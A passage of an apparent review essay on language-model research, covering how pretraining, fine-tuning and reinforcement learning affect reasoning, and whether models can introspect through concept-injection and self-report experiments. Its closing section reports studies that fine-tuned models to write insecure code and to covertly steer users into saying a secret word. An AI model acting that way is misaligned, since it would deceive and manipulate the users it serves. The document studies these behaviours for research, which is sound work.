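The 19-point lead also combines very different results. After reinforcement learning, the two models scored 41.1% and 72.9% on MMLU's exam questions. The first model's average on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, fell from 47.1% before any fine-tuning to 38.9% by the end of post-training. Different test formats may explain part of this drop, but post-training may also have damaged the model, which had never seen such long solutions. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 28.2% and 31.7%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's claim of a 19% lead on "expert-level benchmarks" therefore overstates how much the early data improved performance on expert-level science questions.

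### Variety first, quality later

The table above shows that the large, varied dataset was far better for pretraining than the small one, but Akter and colleagues found the opposite for fine-tuning. Across the three models with early reasoning data, fine-tuning on the small dataset gave an average score of 45.0, against 31.5 for the large one. Doubling the large dataset left the overall score almost unchanged and lowered the maths score by 4.9 points.

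The "quality" of training data may be mostly the length of its answers. One model's maths score rose from 28.4 to 61.0 when it was trained only on examples from a large dataset whose answers were longer than 4,096 tokens. Long working improves scores on these tests, and a model trained on short answers doesn't learn to write it. The same change lowered the model's instruction-following score from 57.6 to 39.9.

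Adding the small dataset to the large one made no difference right after pretraining but raised scores by four points after fine-tuning. Akter's group describes this as a latent benefit that fine-tuning brings out. But the fine-tuning used the same small dataset, so the gain may instead come from more training on those examples.

Careful data selection can also reduce the amount of training text needed. Like Ruis's group, the *MobileLLM-R1* team at Meta used influence scores, in this case to decide how much of each dataset to include. In two rounds of mid-training, they discarded examples that seemed harmful, and by the end few useful ones remained. Their largest model has 950 million parameters and trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn from about 2 trillion unique tokens. It matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests, although Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens.

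The Qwen model has only 600 million parameters, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. The Meta model still took less than a fifth as much computation to train, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, but it takes more computation to run. Most of the selected text was not about reasoning. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, worsened the prediction of code, maths and general knowledge more than leaving out any other dataset.

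The most striking results in *MobileLLM-R1* are due in large part to fine-tuning. The finished model scored 15.5% on AIME, while OLMo-2 and SmolLM2, two larger models with fully open data, scored below 1%. When the team then fine-tuned all three on the same worked solutions, their model scored 57.8% on MATH, OLMo-2 53.0% and SmolLM2 41.4%. Better pretraining still helped, but the shared fine-tuning removed much of OLMo-2's deficit.

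### A thousand examples or a million?

Two papers from early 2025 suggested that fine-tuning needs very little data. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) used 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) used about 800. Both fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on long solutions and got large improvements in competition maths. *LIMO* argues that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use that knowledge.

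Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested the choices behind such datasets in more than 1,000 experiments, as part of a project called OpenThoughts. In most of them, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These were some of the results:

| Choice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Code questions from the 2 best sources | 41.3 |
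| Code questions from the 16 best sources | 36.4 |
| Maths answers chosen at random | 41.6 |
| Maths answers that a GPT model had verified | 40.0 |
| Code solutions written by QwQ-32B | 44.2 |
| Code solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |

Checking the answers didn't help, even though unchecked solutions include wrong ones. A model may learn how to work through a problem even from a solution that ends in a mistake. Selecting difficult questions helped, as did selecting questions that another model answered at length. Several answers to the same question worked about as well as answers to different questions, so the group used 16 answers per question. They concluded that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. But each source they added ranked below the previous ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether diversity would help if the sources were equally good.

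DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than QwQ-32B on several of the tests, but training the smaller student model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions helped less than training it on QwQ-32B's. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1's solutions keep branching into alternatives and contain more redundant steps than those of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A student model may learn these patterns along with the useful steps.

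The group then scaled its best recipe up to 1.2 million examples. Fine-tuning on them raised the Qwen model's average over 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3, and its score on the 2025 AIME from 8% to 53%. Guha and colleagues also report that their data outperformed the s1 and LIMO datasets on the same 7-billion-parameter model. So a thousand good examples can improve reasoning a lot, but a larger set can improve it further. A 32-billion-parameter model may need fewer examples because it already contains more mathematical knowledge.

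As with DistilBERT, the low cost of these fine-tuning sets doesn't include the cost of training the teacher. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to produce a model that reasons better than any existing teacher.

Even with a teacher available, generating and sorting long solutions is expensive, and some run to 91,000 tokens. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, propose judging each solution by its opening. Their method has two stages:

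1. They add random noise to the model's parameters until its average error on the first 100 tokens of the solutions is two to three times as high. A solution usually begins by restating the problem, and the noisy model makes larger errors when the problem is hard. The method discards the easier problems.
2. They fine-tune the model briefly and make several versions that go further in the same direction. If two solutions produce similar errors over their first 1,000 tokens in all these versions, they would also change the model in similar ways. The method therefore groups similar solutions and picks examples from different groups.

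On maths and medical questions, this method beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% and used 91% fewer tokens, and the reduction in tokens is the more impressive result. Its definition of difficulty is indirect, because the group checked it against ratings by a Gemini model. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the same signal and reports that noise makes the gap in error between easy and hard problems up to five times as large.

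### New ability, or ability that was already there?

If 1,000 examples can greatly improve a model, they probably bring out something it had already learned. OpenThoughts provides a little evidence for this. Its fine-tuned model became much better at maths and programming, but its score on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialised knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The examples seem to have taught the model to use its knowledge better without adding the knowledge this test requires.

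Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, to play Countdown. In this game, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama. Even before the training, Qwen sometimes checked its work and backtracked when an attempt failed, while Llama rarely did either.

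Gandhi's group then showed Llama examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples had wrong answers, which fits the finding that checking answers is unnecessary. Continued pretraining on text rich in such habits had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning can make a useful habit more common, but the algorithm can only reward a habit that the model already shows occasionally. Akter and colleagues point out that these experiments used small datasets and narrow tasks.

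DeepSeek-R1's base model had probably been trained on many examples of self-correction, because it was pretrained on an enormous amount of text and people often correct themselves in writing. This makes DeepSeek-R1 a weak counterexample, although *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cites it as proof that self-correction can emerge from reinforcement learning alone, without any fine-tuning examples of it.

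Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the case for existing ability more general in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves every problem in a test 2% of the time would score 2% with one attempt and over 99% with 256. If reinforcement learning then produced a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, that model would be far more useful. But it would score 70% however many attempts it made, because it could no longer solve the other 30%.

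Yue's group found that, in maths, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but worse when both were given enough attempts. The group concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Qwen's improvement with coin-flip rewards fits the group's conclusion about reinforcement learning, because such rewards contain no information about mathematics.

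One objection to Yue's results is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Luck can't fully explain Yue's results, though, because they include programming problems, and a random guess almost never produces a working program.

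Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned a lot of maths and programming, which may be why studies of those subjects find so little new ability.

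In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They found that reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model but not impossible. A model learns from problems it sometimes but not always solves, because it gets no reward if it always fails and has nothing left to learn if it always succeeds.

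*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis. It finds that varied and balanced pretraining data give a model hidden abilities that post-training can activate, and that reinforcement learning keeps helping with more data if the tasks aren't too difficult. It also predicts that fine-tuning works best with a few challenging examples, and that too many can weaken the abilities gained in pretraining. This fits the results from the large mixed dataset in Akter's experiments, but OpenThoughts kept improving up to 1.2 million examples, so how many examples are too many must depend heavily on the data.

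These results suggest that post-training can combine skills learned in pretraining into new ones, but fails when the component skills are missing. This would explain why early reasoning data still helped so much after reinforcement learning in Akter's experiments. But the largest models in these experiments have around 32 billion parameters, many of the models belong to the Qwen family, which has memorised some popular tests, and the reinforcement learning was brief by the standards of the leading companies. Those companies don't publish their training data or let outsiders test their base models with hundreds of attempts per problem, so outsiders can't tell how many of the maths problems their newest models solve were already solvable after pretraining.

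## Do language models know their own states?

Reasoning is fairly easy to grade, because a maths problem has the same answer for every model. The correct answer to a question about what a model knows, will do or is currently computing depends on the model, so experimenters have to establish that answer for each model before they can grade its reply.

### Knowing what one knows

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated when the answer options came in the right format. They also fine-tuned models to predict whether the models knew the answer to a question. Lindsey (2025) summarises this work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, along with a study in which GPT-3 learned to state its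 confidence in words and stayed moderately well calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

Good calibration doesn't prove that a model represents its own uncertainty. When two answers seem about equally likely, ordinary next-token prediction splits the probability between them, which looks like doubt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compare this with a problem in psychology. People judging how well they have memorised something may rely on how familiar it seems. Animals can't describe their confidence, so researchers infer it from behaviour, but critics could explain the same behaviour without any self-monitoring. Researchers needed evidence from the brain as well as behaviour to make progress in that dispute.

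Lindsey and others looked inside one language model and found a mechanism for telling whether the model knows about a person or thing. This mechanism seems to work separately from those that retrieve the facts. It is a modest kind of self-modelling, because its signal depends on what this particular model has learned. But the model can use the signal without examining its own activations, so Lindsey doesn't count it as introspection.

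### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt and asked about the reply they would write, for example what its second character would be or whether it would be an even number. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The group then fine-tuned them on 30,000 such questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

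In the main test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1-70B to predict its own behaviour from examples, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. In another test, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about the model itself. The model's predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, which would be surprising if it had only memorised a description of its old behaviour.

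A likely mechanism is that the network works out its reply internally and then derives the requested property from it. This would also explain why the models were bad at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories, since one forward pass has far too few layers to compose a story. Training on these questions didn't improve performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

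Song and colleagues proposed an explanation, summarised by Lindsey, that doesn't require self-knowledge. Models are better at predicting other models that resemble them in behaviour or design, and every model resembles itself most. They found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would predict. GPT-4o may therefore have done badly because it is very different from Llama, and a model very similar to Llama might have done almost as well as Llama itself. The shift after further fine-tuning also fits this explanation, because the changed model is still most similar to itself.

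In a separate 2025 study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald found that models had no special access even to what they know about language. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) finds some introspection in much larger models and notes that some of the models that had failed were small. Lindsey mostly concedes the similarity argument. He thinks models do predict themselves best, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

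The similarity argument also applies to the advantage that Naphade and colleagues found without fine-tuning, since their other predictors were not very similar to the target model. Their results on ethical dilemmas are harder to explain this way, because those results compare a model only with itself. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would decide after reasoning, its prediction was much closer to its eventual verdict than its quick answer was.

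To find out why, Naphade's group examined the internals of Qwen3-32B. The model's leanings under the prediction prompt and the quick prompt began to differ at layer 60. At that layer, attention from the last token was more spread out under the prediction prompt, which the group calls "attention diffusion". Copying this pattern into the run with the quick prompt produced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers, so more than three-quarters of the difference has some other cause. The prediction prompt is also much longer, which gives attention more tokens to spread over, and it tells the model to expect careful reasoning, which may make the answer more cautious. Testing an equally long prompt about something else would show how much of the effect depends on self-prediction.

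### Injecting a concept

A model can predict its behaviour well without reporting anything about its current state. Concept injection tests such reports by changing the state while leaving the text alone. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used it on nine Claude models. For a word such as "bread", the procedure goes like this:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at a chosen layer, just before it answers.
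2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. What remains is a vector that roughly represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes this question and writes its answer, add the vector to its activations at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
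5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought and then names the right concept.

The order in step 5 matters because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, and a model that has already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Lindsey therefore rejected answers that mentioned the word before claiming to detect anything.

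Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials per setting, the statistical uncertainty range is about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best of many settings probably inflates the figure slightly. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

The result depends heavily on where and how strongly the experimenter injects the vector. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and very strong injections made the answers incoherent. In later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other words. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

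Lindsey found that injection did not increase yes answers to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This is evidence against the explanation that injection simply makes a model say "yes" more often. The model also still reported detecting a thought 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it wasn't reporting a thought just to be able to talk about the injected word. The prompt's explanation does seem to matter. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

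### Thoughts, text and pictures

In another of Lindsey's experiments, models read a sentence while he injected an unrelated word at the same tokens. At moderate injection strengths, they could both repeat the sentence and, when asked what they were thinking about, name the injected word. All the models did this better than chance, so the injection wasn't simply replacing the text.

In a third experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and prefilled its answer with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare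 what it said with earlier activations that represent what it was about to say. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, so this probably relies on a different mechanism from the one that reports injected thoughts.

A model that can distinguish an injected thought from a written sentence may still confuse it with an image. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a model that reads both images and text. With a plain grey image in the prompt, the model correctly reported an injected concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials. This fell to at most 2.7% once the model had processed a real photograph through roughly the first 25 layers. In 69% to 77% of trials, it claimed to see the concept in the picture, even though the experimenters had by then replaced the photograph's activations with those of the grey image.

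### Detecting something without knowing what

Anthropic doesn't let outsiders change Claude's activations, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1-405B. They scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, and they excluded garbled answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
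| Detected an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

(With so few trials without injection, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.)

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected word was. If the detection mechanism had access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "milk" for "bread".

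Three further experiments support the idea that detection and naming are separate processes:

- When the injected word appeared in the prompt, Qwen named it up to 17.7 percentage points more often, but its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points.
- When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, the detection rate barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often at middle and late layers.
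- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers.

These results suggest that the model detects something unusual through an internal signal and then guesses what it is. A long enough injection pushes the model toward the right word. Lindsey required the model to give the correct word, so his 20% partly measures ordinary steering. But steering toward a word can't by itself explain why the model claims to detect a thought before mentioning that word.

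Like Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald found that a model under injection had little general tendency to say yes. In their tests, however, the tendency grew when a question resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and it agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no information, as in itself.

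At some early layers, however, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own state and does not just infer it. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they put the question about Qwen itself in a long prompt, its detection rate at those layers fell to a similar level. Using a short prompt about another model also raised the detection rate for that model, though often not to the first-person rate. Some of the gap may still come from direct access, but Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident that it does. They still think the models introspect in a limited way, because at the best layers detection rates stay well above the rates for absurd claims.

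### Is an unusual state enough?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel want stronger evidence before calling this introspection. They require a model's report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone would reveal, which they call privileged access. They also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as "my normal state was altered", and not merely react to them.

One popular test of whether a model can read its own activations fails the first condition. Researchers run sentences about moral and immoral acts through the model, sort them into two groups by some feature of the resulting activations, and show the model examples with their group labels. The model then has to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words' initial embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. The model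 could therefore have used the meaning of the sentences instead of reading its activations.

They also defined groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the moral labels. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. This removes the evidence for introspection, but it doesn't prove that the model can't introspect, because a person can report being hungry without being able to report the activity of an arbitrary set of brain cells.

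Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the vector. To test what the model detects, Singh's group added "gaslight" trials, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but do not change its activations. Lindsey's basic result held in Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which made a fair number of detections with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials.

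A model that can only answer "injected thought" or "nothing" is arguably reasonable to call an obsession planted by the prompt an "injected thought", so the group added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama's accuracy was near chance and it favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3-27B also passed the simpler test and failed this one. These models seem to detect that something is odd, but not that someone has changed their activations.

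Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. It could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism, because they can't distinguish such a program from real self-monitoring by behaviour alone.

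### Tracing the report inside the network

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own written text and isn't just the injected concept put into words. They therefore reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection.

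Their test also avoids the yes-or-no question. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label or "none", and only its first token counts. A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help it choose among ten positions, and no second model has to judge the answer.

Three small open models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the change. Naming the concept in the text without injecting it didn't produce the effect either. Together with the apple result, this suggests a mechanism that responds to many meaningful concepts but often doesn't identify which one is present.

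These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. The scores also depended heavily on the labels. Llama 3.1-8B found the position in 72% of trials when the labels were digits in order, but in only 27% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, it named a position in 87% of the trials that had no injection.

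The group then traced the model's answer to two sets of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a position, and in a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select which one. When the group redirected the router heads' attention to another token, the model most often named that token's position. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without injection, the model more often answered "none", even if the router heads still carried information about the position.

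This is much better evidence than a fluent answer, because the report changes when the experimenters change the components that seem to produce it. It also supports the distinction between detecting a change and identifying it, although here the model identifies a location, not a concept. But an alarm with a location display could work the same way. The circuit doesn't show that the network represents the change as a fact about itself, which is what Singh's group asks for.

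The mechanism may also detect more than the model reports. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which their two models denied detecting anything and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of yes to no was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell towards the end of the network. On ordinary questions with the answer no, injection lowered the ratio instead. Macar and colleagues, whose work Zou's paper summarises, describe a similar process, in which later features produce a "no" unless earlier ones suppress them. A low detection rate can therefore mean that the final layers override the signal, not that it is missing.

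*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly summarises the earlier research as showing that models are far better at detecting an injection than at identifying it, and that simple yes-or-no tests partly measure a shift towards answering yes.

### Does self-knowledge grow with scale?

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were the best at detecting and naming injected thoughts. He concludes that greater overall intelligence probably helps, but among the other models, performance was not strongly related to capability. In another experiment, he told models to think about an unrelated word while copying a sentence, and he found that word in the activations of every model.

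The Claude models also differ in much more than scale. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, and it changed their data and post-training between generations. Before post-training, the models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none detected real ones at a higher rate than it gave false alarms. Some older models tended not to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better, although several of these also gave many false alarms. A newer model might therefore score higher because it is more likely to report a signal that older models also had.

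Studies of open models, whose sizes are public, don't show a clear trend either. The scores in the table are comparable only within each test.

| Test | Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the position of an injection | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 44% |
| | Gemma 3-12B | 12 billion | 66% |
| Detecting an injection, best layer | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 54% |
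| | Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 32% |
| Average score on Naphade's four tasks | Llama 3.3-70B | 70 billion | 67% |
| | Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 56% |

In the last two tests, the larger model did worse. Hermes 4, the largest model with a published size in Naphade's comparison, came last. Those scores are hard to interpret, though, because the paper's text describes Qwen3-235B as much worse than the rest at predicting itself, while its table ranks it fourth. Models of similar size can also behave very differently. In Singh's experiments, Llama 3.1-70B reported many injections and Qwen2.5-72B reported almost none.

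None of this rules out an effect of scale, because the models in each comparison come from different developers, and differences in training could hide it. The best evidence for such an effect concerns calibration, the most modest grade of self-modelling, which Kadavath's group found to be good in larger models. For reports of internal states, the evidence comes from one company's two best models, tested before the end of 2025, and none of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same post-training, and measure false alarms as well as detections. Until someone does this, it is a reasonable guess that introspection comes with scale, but there is better evidence that two models of the same size can differ enormously.

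## Can training give a model a truer picture of itself?

Suppose a model writes insecure code but says that its code is secure. Training could make the two match in three ways. It could teach the model to report its habits accurately, whatever they are. It could teach the model to say "my code often has security holes" without teaching it anything about its other habits. Or it could teach the model to write secure code, which would make its original statement true.

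A test right after training can't distinguish these cases, because the report matches the code in all of them. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the model's code again, using training examples that contain only code and no statements about the model.

| What the training changed | Report right after training | Report after the code changes again |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of self-reports | Correct | Changes with the code |
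| What the model says about itself | Correct | Stays the same and is now wrong |
| The model's conduct | Correct | Stays the same and is now wrong |

Training a model on documents that describe it correctly can raise its test scores without giving it any self-knowledge. The model can answer questions about itself by recalling those documents, as it would recall the boiling point of water, and its answers will be right only as long as the documents are. Binder and colleagues ran an early control for this by changing a model's behaviour, and found that its self-predictions shifted too. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, similarly call a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. A memorised sentence doesn't meet this definition, because the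 model would produce it in any state.

### Macbeth chooses a condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tried to train accuracy directly. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no one could guess. They invented 100 characters who each faced one kind of decision, so that Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character the group drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character picked the option with the higher score:

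score = weight 1 × attribute 1 + ... + weight 5 × attribute 5

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used a further set of the models' choices to calculate which weights the models were applying. They asked the models to state the weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't infer them from their own earlier choices.

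In a second round, the group trained the models on true reports for half the characters, one per character, and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained on choices and true reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
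| Decisions without trained preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same decisions, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A memorised description can't explain the improvement to about 0.75, because every character had different random weights and the report training never included the weights of the characters in the test. People who describe their own decisions reach about 0.80 at best, according to the paper.

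The last two rows show that the gain carried over to decisions the group had not trained the model to make, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because those preferences come from the model's general knowledge of what people like. The model could use the same knowledge to state the weights without representing how it decides, and the training may have taught it to express that knowledge more precisely. Asking a different model with the same training to guess GPT-4o's weights would help settle this.

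Plunkett's group didn't test whether the gain extends beyond weighing attributes. They also leave open whether the models introspect at all, because learning to choose by certain weights might, as a side effect, make a model inclined to state those weights.

### Explaining one's own activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what happens inside the network. They used existing tools for analysing networks to produce the correct answers, then fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of these answers. For example, if a direction in the activations responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct description might be "city names". The explaining model receives the direction as a vector in place of an ordinary token.

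The table shows how well different models described the activations of Llama 3.1-8B. The first score rates descriptions of single features, the kind of direction used in training. The second measures how well a description of a complete activation vector, a kind of input not used in training, predicts where similar activations occur. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model that explains | Single features | Complete activations |
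|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1-8B explained its own internals better than Qwen or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could explain them. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But Llama 3-8B, a close relative, explained Llama 3.1-8B just as well, which fits the previous section's argument that the advantage comes from similarity. The 70-billion-parameter model uses vectors of a different length, so it needs a learned translation of the smaller model's vectors. Starting from a better translation raised its second score from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from receiving vectors in a familiar format.

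The group fine-tuned a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original. The copy therefore learned to describe the model as it was before the training, which is not quite self-explanation. The group acknowledges this and argues that explaining the original is more useful anyway.

In another of their tasks, Qwen3-8B received multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training, it got 8.9% of these fully right. It said its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the true share was about half. Training raised its score to 83.4%, while a Llama model with the same training scored 58.1% when predicting Qwen. This task has more obvious practical value, because it could help users notice when a hint has decided an answer. But Qwen may only be working out how it would answer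 the question without the hint, which doesn't require it to know why it chose its original answer.

### Habits that no example named

Some models describe themselves correctly without being trained on self-reports. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing a gamble over a safe payment, without naming the habit. The models trained to choose gambles then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training text can't have contained this description of the models. Either the models have some access to the habit, or the training that produced it also produced the self-description.

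Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments to see how little training is enough. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Their smallest adapter changes a single matrix in a single layer:

new matrix = old matrix + scale × (one column × one row)

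With this adapter, the model described its taste for risk correctly in every test answer, and a model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 85% of answers. With a much larger adapter in every layer, the scores were 100% and 82%. In the third experiment, the model learned to steer a user into saying a secret word. The small adapter scored 56% to 66%, depending on the word, somewhat worse than the large one's 68% to 72%. Adding one constant vector to the activations worked about as well as the small adapter.

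This makes the simpler explanation more plausible. A vector that pushes a model towards risk would make it choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, one of the test questions. The habit and the report would then have the same cause, and the model wouldn't need to observe its own choices. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code also pointed in unrelated directions. When the group used one in place of the other, at most 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. Fine-tuning on a habit therefore doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to observe oneself. The reports might still meet Comsa and Shanahan's criterion, since the state that the vector creates does cause them, but they would not meet that of Singh's group, which also requires the model to represent something about its own state.

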